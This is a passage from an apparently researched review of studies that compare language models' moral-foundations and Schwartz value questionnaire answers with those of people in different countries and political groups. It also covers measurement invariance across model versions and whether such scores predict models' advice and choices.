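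Moral profiles also differ between countries. In Atari and colleagues' MFQ-2 data, the 515 American respondents rated care higher than any other foundation, whereas the 517 Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings and rated loyalty highly. Across 19 populations in the same research, Münker found the most variation in authority, loyalty and purity. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* notes that the respondents all had enough education to complete an online survey, so the averages may not represent whole countries.

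Average rankings of the Schwartz values are similar in most countries. People usually rank benevolence, universalism and self-direction highest and power lowest, with tradition and stimulation also low. Older people and more religious people tend to give more weight to tradition and conformity, and people with more education give more weight to self-direction. Women score slightly higher than men on benevolence and universalism, and lower on power and achievement.

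A model that ranks benevolence near the top and power last resembles nearly every national population. Its rankings of tradition, conformity, security and self-direction would better show which group it is closest to, but those rankings depend most on how researchers ask the question.

### Default answers: liberals or conservatives?

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues gave moral statements to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model with few safeguards. In the default condition, the prompt explained the answer scale and did not mention a political identity. The researchers then averaged the four models' answers.

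| Foundation | Models minus liberals | Models minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| Fairness | +0.29 | +0.97 |
| Loyalty | +0.95 | +0.66 |
| Authority | +1.30 | +0.48 |
| Purity | +1.70 | +0.65 |

The models scored higher than both liberals and conservatives on every foundation, so they matched neither group. They were closer to liberals on care and fairness and to conservatives on the other three.

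The models' profile was closer in shape to that of conservatives than to that of liberals. Care and fairness led the binding foundations by 1.1 points less in the models than among liberals, but by only about 0.25 points more than among conservatives. The paper describes answers from 1 to 6, but its prompt asks for numbers from 0 to 5. If the researchers did not convert the answers, all five model scores would be off by the same amount, which would not change this comparison.

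The resemblance to conservatives may have little to do with politics. Agreeing with any of these statements raises a foundation's score, so a model that tends to agree with everything gets a high, flat profile. A flat profile alone can put a model closest to conservatives, as it probably did with GPT-3. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues acknowledge that a tendency to agree, or their own prompt, could explain the high scores.

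The result may not hold for larger or newer models either. GPT-4o mini is a small model, and its lead in the MFQ-30 scores reported by Costa and colleagues was just over half of GPT-4.1's. Averaging the four models could also hide the difference between one that looks liberal and one that agrees with nearly everything.

Aksoy reported MFQ-2 profiles with care highest and equality lowest. These profiles look liberal only in their emphasis on care, because the left especially values equality.

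### Default answers: Americans or Chinese?

The Chinese government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values, so one might expect them to answer more like Chinese people than American models do. Haslett and colleagues tested this with their 20 models, ten from each country. They standardized each model's and each person's 36 MFQ-2 ratings to a mean of 0, then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's. For standardized ratings, this equals the ordinary correlation. It is high if a model and a person rate the same items above their own averages, even if one of them gives higher ratings throughout.

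All 20 models resembled the American respondents more than the Chinese ones. On average, a model's correlation with an American was 0.175 higher than with a Chinese respondent, and this gap did not detectably depend on the model's country. Chinese models resembled the Americans slightly less on 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified, but this reduced a gap of 0.30 by only about 0.03.

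Care accounts for about a third of the MFQ-2 gap, which shrank by 0.056 when the researchers removed the six care items. They suggest that training models to be harmless has much the same effect everywhere, because harm is the opposite of care. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on answers from American models, and about half of the text on the web is in English. Among the survey questions, those on homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits without entitlement contributed most. Like the Americans, the models considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and claiming such benefits less justifiable.

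Some of the MFQ-2 gap probably comes from the human data, because even the average Chinese profile correlated slightly better with individual Americans than with individual Chinese respondents. This can happen if the Chinese respondents disagree more with each other or answer less consistently, since any profile would then fit them less well. Haslett and colleagues found that each model's gap was much larger than that of the average Chinese profile. The survey questions are stronger evidence because on those the average Chinese profile fitted Chinese individuals better than Americans, as expected.

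The comparison involves only two countries, so it can't show that models resemble Americans more than they resemble, say, Swedes or Canadians.

### The language of the questionnaire

If a model learned the morality of each language's speakers, its answers should move towards those of Japanese people when the questions are in Japanese. Aksoy compared the average MFQ-2 scores in English, French, Spanish and Russian with those in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. She calls the first group WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The label fits only loosely, since the WEIRD group includes Russian but not Japanese, even though Japan is rich and democratic.

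The table shows how much higher two OpenAI models scored in the first group of languages. The protocol was the same for both.

| Foundation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.63 | +0.37 |
| Equality | −0.08 | −0.48 |
| Proportionality | +0.92 | +0.04 |
| Loyalty | +0.57 | +0.07 |
| Authority | +0.34 | −0.22 |
| Purity | +0.32 | +0.26 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave higher ratings in the first group of languages on five of the six foundations, by an average of 0.45 points over all six. In GPT-4o mini, the average difference was almost zero. The older model thus generally tended to pick lower numbers in the second group, and the newer one did not. But GPT-4o mini's priorities still varied with the language, and the priority it gave to equality varied more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's had.

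Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages. Averaged over all six, GPT-4o mini did not differ detectably from people on loyalty or authority, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ detectably on loyalty or proportionality. Both differed most from people on care. They presumably scored higher than people did, since the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on care than either GPT model and matched people.

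An average over six languages can look human even if a model scores too high in one language and too low in another. Aksoy's results for each language show larger errors in Arabic and Japanese than in English. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) also found that one multilingual model agreed most with World Values Survey and European Values Study respondents in WEIRD countries. The model's answers varied with the language, but not in a way that preserved the moral differences between countries.

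### Default answers compared with 50,116 Europeans

Large national surveys can also show which people within a country a model resembles. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with all 50,116 respondents to the 2023–24 European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two DeepSeek models and three Mistral configurations.

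The researchers selected 47 questions, 21 of which are portraits from a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The others are about trust, climate change, gender equality, gay rights, income differences, European unification, the left–right scale and obedience in children. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times in English and took its most common answer. The main analysis leaves out questions that at least one model never answered, several of which are on controversial topics.

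For each person and each question, they calculated:

alignment = 1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's, as a share of the scale)

They then averaged this over the questions. Alignment was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and lower for more religious people. The table gives some of the differences, averaged over the ten models:

| Groups, higher alignment first | Difference in alignment |
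|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and the least aligned religious groups (Muslims and Eastern Orthodox) | 0.051 |
| People who feel most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The difference between Sweden and Bulgaria is about half a step on a six-point scale. Some results don't fit the stereotype of an urban professional. People on farms or in the countryside had higher alignment than city dwellers, and people who spent the least time online had higher alignment than average.

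Wightman and colleagues predicted each person's alignment with each model from country, from 15 social and demographic characteristics, or from both. They measured *R*², the share of the differences between people that a prediction explains, on respondents left out when building the prediction. Country alone explained 7% of the differences for Mistral Large, 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15% to 22% for the other eight models. The 15 characteristics together explained about as much or less. Combined with country, they explained 28% to 43%. The study does not report separate shares for education, income or religion, so their importance has to be judged from the gaps between groups.

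Demographic differences explain little of why models match some countries more closely than others. The researchers reweighted each national sample to give all countries a similar mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, and the spread between countries hardly changed. A Swede and a Bulgarian with the same education and income would still tend to differ in how closely a model matches them.

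For most models, country mattered much less when the researchers used only the 21 Schwartz portraits. The full set of questions also covers topics such as gay rights and climate policy, which countries debate very differently. Some of the religious gap may come from the same questions, because models either refuse to answer them or support equal rights. The finding that models resemble secular people therefore reflects political opinions as well as Schwartz's basic values.

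### Successive versions in the European comparison

The same study directly compares three pairs of versions. The spread is the standard deviation of the 30 countries' average alignment.

| Step | Average alignment | Spread between countries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 0.591 to 0.581 | 0.025 to 0.025 |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4 | 0.611 to 0.608 | 0.023 to 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 0.703 to 0.745 | 0.032 to 0.021 |

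The GPT and DeepSeek models barely changed. Claude Opus became more similar to Europeans on average, and the similarity varied less by country. However, according to the paper's main text, Opus 4.7 tends to choose the middle of the scale, so the greater similarity may not mean that its values are more representative.

A middle answer is at most half the scale away from anyone's answer. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a model that always chose the middle would have an average alignment of about 0.75, and one that always chose the same end would have about 0.5. The score of 0.745 could therefore come from cautious answers as well as from shared values. The researchers warn that a model's absolute score means little because it changes with the questions and with random variation in the answers. The differences between human groups were much more stable.

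Averages over the ten models also hide differences in which groups each model resembles. On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest respondents less well than others, but this pattern came from combining models with different age profiles. Nine models matched women slightly better than men, while Claude Opus 4.7 matched men better by a very small margin.

### Predicting the answers of 48 countries

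A model whose own answers resemble those of Swedes might still accurately predict what Moroccans value. Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari tested this in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2026). They asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2, repeating each question ten times (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). They compared the resulting 103,680 estimates with answers from 90,802 people, which they had adjusted to match each country's mix of age and sex.

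The models overestimated the moral concerns of some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of some non-Western countries, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries and to underestimate equality and purity almost everywhere.

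The researchers collected answers from another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, then questioned the models in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concerns, so English alone can't explain the errors. The models also made large errors about non-Western populations on a questionnaire from a different theory, which treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation. Similarly, in *EvalMORAAL* (2025), the moral judgments of 20 models agreed better with survey answers from Western regions than with those from elsewhere.

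Zewail and colleagues attribute the errors to Western training data and to post-training by mostly Western reviewers. The models may also use their own default answers when they have little information about a country. That would be consistent with the errors, because GPT models' own MFQ-2 scores in Aksoy's data were high on care and low on equality and purity. Comparing each version's errors with its own default profile could test this explanation.

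The study's abstract and Dolan's account combine the GPT versions, so they don't show whether GPT-4o predicted more accurately than GPT-3.5. People are also an imperfect standard for comparison. Atari points out that liberals and conservatives misjudge each other's moral values in predictable ways. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) studied these misjudgments in 2,212 Americans.

### Imitating liberals and conservatives

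Early language models could already adopt a political style. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) prompted GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT models to write as liberals or conservatives, and the models' arguments used the moral foundations associated with each side. But sounding like a conservative is easier for a model than matching the average conservative's questionnaire scores.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tried two ways of producing those scores. In the explicit condition, they simply told the models to answer from a liberal or conservative perspective. In the persona condition, they added a short biography, with 14 for each side. One conservative persona was a 61-year-old Protestant who owned a hardware store in Iowa. The table shows how far the models' answers were above or below those of the real group:

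| Foundation | Liberal, explicit | Liberal, persona | Conservative, explicit | Conservative, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
| Purity | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +1.38 |

The paper's own table leaves out some minus signs and adds a wrong one. The signs here follow from its other comparisons.

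The explicit instruction worked well for liberals, with no error above 0.3 points. It worked badly for conservatives, detectably changing the default answers only on fairness. Personas reduced the errors on care and fairness for conservatives but made those on the binding foundations much worse. Models playing conservatives scored nearly 1.4 points higher on authority and purity than real conservatives, while models playing liberals scored lower on authority than real liberals.

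This looks like stereotyping, but the personas may have contributed. Each combined several traits that polls associate with one side, and some combined nearly all of them, so a real person with the same biography might also have stronger views than the average conservative. One of the liberal personas lived in Singapore, although the researchers based the traits on surveys of Americans. The human data also date from 2009 or earlier, and liberals and conservatives may have changed since then.

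### Imitating nationalities

In Haslett and colleagues' study, telling a model that it came from China or the United States did little to make its answers more like those of people from that country. On the MFQ-2, the model's correlation with a country's respondents rose by 0.014 when the persona matched the country and by 0.017 when the language did. Both increases are small next to the default gap of 0.175 between its correlations with American and Chinese respondents.

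Münker prompted six open-weight models to answer as people from 19 countries. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model came closest to the human averages, with an average difference of 0.82, and Mistral 7B was furthest at 3.49. These numbers can't be ordinary differences between ratings, because one model's result for Japan is 4.34 and two answers on a five-point scale can't differ by more than 4. They may be sums over several foundations, so using them only to compare models is safer.

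Larger models were not reliably better at this. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was less accurate than the small one, but the large Mistral model was far more accurate than the small one. All the models had trouble with Japan.

Münker concludes that models flatten moral differences between cultures, but some models did this much more than others. The assigned country made a detectable difference to only two of the 36 items for Mistral 7B, compared with 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and 34 for the small Qwen model. A detectable difference can still be small or in the wrong direction, but Qwen's answers clearly varied by country.

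### Nearest to a group, but outside its range

A model can be closer to educated liberal Westerners than to anyone else and still differ from all human groups. Suppose that liberals average 4 on care and 1.5 on purity, conservatives average 3.5 and 3, and a model scores 5 and 0. The straight-line distances are:

- model to liberals: √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8
- model to conservatives: √(1.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.4
- liberals to conservatives: √(0.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.6

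Liberals are by far the nearest group to the model, but the model is further from liberals than liberals are from conservatives. It differs from conservatives in the same direction as liberals do, but by a larger amount. A headline that such a model "has liberal values" would leave out how far it is from liberals.

On the care and fairness scales of the MFQ-30, GPT-4.1 scored well above the Norwegians in Andersen and Dichas's study, and on purity it scored well below them. In the World Values Survey comparison, most models were further from their most similar country than any two human groups were from each other.

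A model can also combine scores that are ordinary individually but unusual together. In Aksoy's results, care ranks first and equality last, an odd combination for someone on the left. This may happen because different parts of the training data shape different answers. For instance, examples about avoiding harm could raise the care score without affecting answers about equal incomes.

Group averages cover a much narrower range than individual answers do. If half of a group answers 5 and the other half answers 2, the average is 3.5, although nobody gave that answer. A model that answers 5 is well above the group's average, yet it agrees with half of the people in it. Comparing a model with national averages therefore makes it look more unusual than comparing it with individuals would.

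In Andersen and Dichas's data, Gemma 4's averaged profile had a smaller squared distance from the Norwegian average than the respondents had on average, despite the model's high care and fairness scores. Qwen3-14B's squared distance was somewhat larger than the respondents' mean. Gemma 4's overall profile was therefore no more unusual than those of many individual Norwegians.

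## Do the scores mean the same thing in each generation, and do they predict behaviour?

No study was found that tests whether a moral foundations or Schwartz score means the same thing in successive versions of a model. Several studies test whether the scores predict behaviour, comparing them with a model's advice or its choices in everyday situations. The match is mostly poor, although some of these tests have weaknesses.

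### When are two scores comparable?

A score stands in for a trait that researchers can't observe directly, such as the weight a respondent gives to authority. Two scores are comparable only if the items relate to the trait in the same way for both respondents. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues for replacing human tests with ones made for AI, gives a formal definition that amounts to this:

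probability of the answers, given trait and group = probability of the answers, given trait alone

For scores to mean the same thing in two groups, respondents with the same level of a trait must be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. Here the groups would be an older and a newer version of a model.

In one of the six authority items in the MFQ-30, respondents rate how relevant it is whether an action caused chaos or disorder. In an invented example, two versions of a model give authority exactly the same weight, and both answer 3 to the other five items. The older version takes "disorder" to mean riots and answers 3 again. The newer version takes it to include peaceful protests, which it doesn't consider wrong, and answers 0. The model's authority score falls from 3.0 to 2.5, although the weight it gives authority hasn't changed.

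One item out of six can shift the average by at most 5/6, or 0.83 points. In the data from Costa and colleagues, authority fell by 0.75 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and by 0.72 from DeepSeek V3 to V3.1. A near-complete reversal of the answer to a single item could therefore produce either fall. The fall of 0.86 from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 mini would require changed answers to at least two items.

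Researchers usually test invariance with a model of each item:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and the intercept is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on it. In the example, the item about disorder has a lower intercept in the newer version. If the newer version gave the same cautious answer whatever its attitude to authority, the item's loading would be zero. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, describes the test as three steps:

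| Step | What must be the same in both groups | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The scales don't measure the same traits |
| Metric | The loadings | Items carry different weights in the two groups |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Researchers can't directly compare the groups' scores |

A habit of choosing high or low numbers, whatever the item says, also breaks invariance. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the score, to separate this habit from personality traits in 56 models. The habit accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. It was weaker in the commercial models than in the open ones, though the difference was clear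 for only two of the five traits. A more capable successor could therefore score differently just because its habit is weaker. The MFQ-30 has no reverse-keyed items with which to detect the habit. Centring removes the habit from Schwartz scores if it affects every item equally.

### Has anyone tested invariance across versions?

The closest result comes from *AI Psychometrics: Evaluating the Psychological Reasoning of Large Language Models with Psychometric Validities* (2026), a different paper from the one by Pellert and colleagues. It compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and Llama 2 with Llama 3, and reports consistently higher loadings for the newer model in each pair. The paper treats this as a sign of better psychometric quality, but it is also the kind of difference the metric step is meant to detect. If an item depends more strongly on the trait in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, the same change in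 the trait produces a larger change in GPT-4's score.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests invariance between people and models that imitate them on a personality questionnaire. In the reported conditions, the items grouped the same way for people and for Gemma 4's imitations of them. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, the researchers often had to remove items to get the same grouping. These results concern imitation, so they don't show whether the default profiles of two versions of a model are comparable. *Knowing But Not Doing* lists consistency across releases as a topic for future research.

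Such a test needs many respondents, but a model version is in one sense a single respondent. Researchers can treat repeated runs as different people, or have the model play hundreds of characters, but the result may depend on the characters they choose. The usual criteria may also be too lenient. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that random groupings of items can resemble the human grouping closely enough to count as a "fair" match, at least on a questionnaire with 17 items and three traits.

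Publishing both versions' answers to every item would be a simpler check. If the newer version really gives authority less weight, its ratings should fall on most of the six authority items and on reworded copies of them. A fall on only one item would suggest that the newer version interprets that item differently. Researchers could also prompt each version to explain what an item means, although the explanation might not describe how it produced the rating.

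### Do models' answers form Schwartz's circle?

In people, compatible values tend to rise and fall together. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, asked whether this also happens within a single session with a model. They gave the 57 items of the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, with all the items in one prompt. They repeated this 300 times with each of five prompts and compared the results with those of 53,472 people:

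1. They calculated how strongly each pair of the nineteen values correlated across the 300 sessions.
2. They drew a map on which strongly correlated values lay close together. In human data, this map is roughly Schwartz's circle.
3. They rotated and shifted the model's map to fit the human one as well as possible.
4. They added up the squared distances between the two positions of each value. A result of 0 would be a perfect match.

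In the basic prompt, Rozen and colleagues only asked the model how much each person described was "like you". In the others, they told it to answer as somebody with a particular name, as somebody of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character it had invented, or as a person with one stated value, such as obeying all laws. They call the last a value anchor. The table gives the mismatch with the human map at a temperature of 0.7.

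| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic details | Invented character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

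Value anchors most reliably restored the human pattern of relations between values. The basic prompt, which produces the default profile, did badly in every model. But many combinations of model and prompt gave average rankings of the values close to people's, with correlations above .8, so a human-like ranking doesn't guarantee that the values relate to each other as they do in people.

The anchors work because naming one value changes the ratings of the others. A model prompted to answer as a protector of nature also gives high ratings to neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and low ratings to opposite ones. This shows that the models have learned which values go together in people. It is little evidence of the models' own priorities, since the prompt supplies a different priority each time.

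Rozen and colleagues conclude from results with the basic prompt that models aren't individuals with a coherent set of priorities, because the models' answers either barely varied between sessions or were inconsistent across questions about the same value. Only the inconsistency supports that conclusion. A person with firm values who filled in the form 300 times would also give nearly the same answers each time, and the small differences would probably not form a circle.

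Rozen and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and reported similar results, but gave no figures. So the poor match under the basic prompt was probably not new in GPT-4, but this doesn't show that the items worked the same way in both GPT generations.

### Do abstract principles match verdicts on particular acts?

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the MFQ-30 and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes in the same conversation. They ran each model 200 times, with the vignettes first in half the runs, and treated each valid run as one participant. They dropped Gemini Pro and Llama 2, which rarely or never produced usable answers.

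They first used Cronbach's alpha to check whether answers about the same foundation correlated within each test. An alpha of 1 means perfect consistency, and .7 is a common minimum. They then tried to predict each run's vignette ratings from its questionnaire scores.

| Respondents | Average alpha, MFQ-30 | Average alpha, vignettes | Share of variation in vignette ratings that the questionnaire explains |
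|---|---|---|---|
| People | .74 | .87 | 17% to 38% |
| GPT-4 | .81 | .72 | 1% to 6% |
| Claude 2.1 | .46 | .91 | 4% to 10% |

In the human data, each foundation's questionnaire score helped predict ratings of violations of that foundation. In GPT-4, this was true only of loyalty. In Claude, the purity score predicted ratings of every kind of violation, which looks more like general severity than a specific concern with purity. The paper describes both models as consistent within each test, but Claude's internal consistency on the questionnaire was .46, well below the usual minimum.

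Nunes and colleagues call the mismatch between the tests hypocrisy. However, their analysis tests whether runs with unusually high fairness scores also condemned cheating unusually harshly. People with high scores differ from people with low scores in lasting ways, whereas runs of one model differ largely by chance. Even a model that applied fixed principles to every vignette could therefore show no relationship. The result is still somewhat informative, because the earlier answers were in the conversation and could have influenced the later ones.

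Comparing averages would be a better test. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores lowest on purity in the MFQ-30 but ranks purity violations second worst in the vignettes, though the two sets of items differ.

### Reference letters, housing tips and moral advice

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire scores of open and commercial models with their behaviour on three tasks. The study tested 17 models, but one couldn't follow the task instructions.

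- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women. The researchers counted stereotyped words, such as "ambitious" for men and "warm" for women.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people who described themselves as white or black. The researchers compared the neighbourhoods' incomes, rents, unemployment and similar figures.
- For the moral foundations, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the action that fitted the foundation, and it agreed with human judges in 88% of a sample.

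Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other as they do in people. For example, models with higher racism scores tended to have higher sexism scores, with a correlation of .47. But none of the scores predicted behaviour well. Across models, the correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative for all five moral foundations, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters.

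Within model lines, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but to recommend worse neighbourhoods to black users. In Qwen2.5, the gap between recommendations for white and black users grew from 0.86 in the smallest model to 3.21 in the largest. A developer who relied on the questionnaire could therefore think a new model was less biased when its recommendations had become more biased. Some of this pattern may arise because a small model with little information about Chicago chooses almost at random, which would make it look fair.

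The test is weaker for the foundations because the models gave such similar advice. The table shows the share of dilemmas in which they favoured each foundation. The averages are this report's own calculations from the paper's figures.

| Foundation | Average of 16 models | Range | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .56 | .44 to .64 | .60 | .57 |
| Fairness | .65 | .59 to .71 | .69 | .68 |
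| Loyalty | .37 | .32 to .46 | .38 | .40 |
| Authority | .28 | .23 to .34 | .28 | .34 |
| Purity | .51 | .39 to .57 | .57 | .50 |

The models differ so little that chance can easily change their order, and a questionnaire could hardly predict it. But the order of the foundations matches the questionnaire results. Every model favoured authority least and loyalty second least, and care and fairness have the highest averages. The questionnaires may therefore describe what models have in common better than how they differ. This agreement is only rough, because the dilemmas are harder for some foundations than for others.

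The scoring of some dilemmas is also debatable. In one, a family dog has seriously injured a child, and advice to spare the dog counts against care. But that advice could come from concern for the dog, and one of the MFQ-30's care items is about hurting a defenceless animal.

The two Llama models allow a rare direct comparison of the advice given by different versions. Authority rose by .06 and purity fell by .07, while the other three scores barely changed. Both shifts are larger than the usual variation between runs, but they go in opposite directions, so they aren't evidence of a general decline in the binding foundations.

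### Value ratings against replies and choices

For Schwartz values, Song and colleagues compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open models with the probability that each model would give certain replies to real questions. They used the replies from the *Value Portrait* study, whose links to values come from human answers. A value's score was the average log-probability of its replies:

score of a value = average of log *P*(reply | question)

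Two versions of the portrait questionnaire, the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21, produced similar value rankings, with an average correlation of .74. The PVQ-40 ranking correlated only .31 on average with the ranking from the replies. This second correlation also varied between Qwen generations, at .72 and .45 for the two Qwen2.5 models and .52 and −.08 for the two Qwen3 models. With only ten values per ranking, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't justify assuming that a PVQ-40 profile predicts replies equally well in each generation.

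Song and colleagues suggest that models can tell what a questionnaire item measures. Asked whether an item measured a given value, models did fairly well on the PVQ-40, with an average accuracy score (F1) of .68 out of 1, but scored only .10 on the realistic replies. A model that recognizes benevolence in an item can give the answer its training favours. When models played a right-wing person, their questionnaire scores shifted much as those of real right-wing people differ from the average, but the probabilities of their replies shifted mostly the other way.

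The formula may exaggerate the disagreement. A long reply usually has a lower total probability than a short one, and the formula as printed doesn't correct for length. If the replies for one value are longer, that value will look less important.

*Knowing But Not Doing* asked models to choose between actions. Its researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as careers, money and family. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote an action to match each Schwartz value, and the researchers combined these into 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models answered the questions and the PVQ-40, as did 47 Americans who passed the attention checks, though each American saw only about a hundred of the questions.

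Stated and chosen values correlated at .32 for the models and .41 for the people. Both correlations are low, so the gap between stated and chosen values isn't unique to models. The models did understand the options, since the four that were tested picked the matching action 89% of the time when the researchers named a value.

The ten models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of .99 or more between every pair. This included Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though its questionnaire profile correlated with the others at only .70 on average. PVQ-40 scores could likewise shift between two versions of a model without any change in the advice they give.

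The average human choices also correlated at .99 with the models' choices, which suggests that some options were better advice whatever the adviser's values. In one case, a separated parent objects to the father's plan to introduce their son to his new partner. One option is to insist on being consulted about all such plans, and another is to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents agreed. Advisers with very different values might recommend the meeting.

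In the value-conflict study by Zhang and colleagues, the questionnaire predicted behaviour somewhat better. For the six values whose average shifts the paper reports, the values' order on the PVQ-40 correlates with their order in the stories at about .71, by this report's calculation. Averaging over ten models removes some noise, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the .31 and .32 above. Conformity was the clearest failure, scoring lower in the stories than on the questionnaire for nine of the ten models. Its average drop was about twice the largest change between any two versions in that study.

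A default score predicts even less once somebody gives the model a role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the answers supported the value most when the model argued for it, less when it had no role, and least when it argued against it. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max put any value first, including power and hedonism, when Zhang and colleagues told them to live by it. But when prompts invited criticism of a value, no model gave a negative overall verdict on universalism or self-direction, although all ten turned against power, conformity and tradition.

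### Would a questionnaire made for language models do better?

The scores might predict behaviour poorly because they describe machines using human concepts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests this with 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers formed five traits, and the scores were highly repeatable.

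He then had the models respond to 20 ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses. On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only .09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, so unreliability can't explain the low average. The highest correlation was .40, for verbosity. The correlation for caution was −.14, although the raters agreed relatively well about which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded than average.

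Changing the concepts therefore didn't close the gap. The study is also a reason to be careful with AI judges. For one trait, roughly how well a model engages with the user, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings by three other language models but at only .18 with ratings by people. Jung and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used GPT-4o as their judge. Both teams checked it against human readers, but mainly on individual answers, and that kind of check can miss a bias that language models share.

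### What the scores can still show

A questionnaire score can be useful even if it doesn't predict behaviour. Shao and colleagues ask only whether the questionnaires produce repeatable and distinctive patterns of answers, and they make no claim about inner states. Many scores do well by that standard. They are often stable when researchers repeat the same prompt, and models from the same developer tend to answer similarly.

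A model's statements about values are also a kind of behaviour. People ask chatbots whether children should respect authority or whether loyalty matters more than honesty, and a questionnaire samples answers to such questions fairly directly. If a new version agrees less strongly that children should respect authority, users who ask about it may get a different answer, even if the model's advice on a real dispute with a teacher hasn't changed.

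Requiring strict invariance may also be too demanding. *GYROval* reports that some researchers who compare countries consider the requirement excessive, while others have shown that ignoring it can distort conclusions. The benchmark builds on an index of "emancipative values" from human surveys, and only the part about personal choices, such as divorce and abortion, works the same way across countries. Rejecting every measure that fails the test would also mean giving up many comparisons between people.

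Decades of research link people's scores on these questionnaires to their behaviour, but there is no comparable record for language models, and developers can change how a model answers within weeks. If a new version scores lower on authority, that is a good reason to test its advice about bosses, teachers and the police, but the score can't replace the test.
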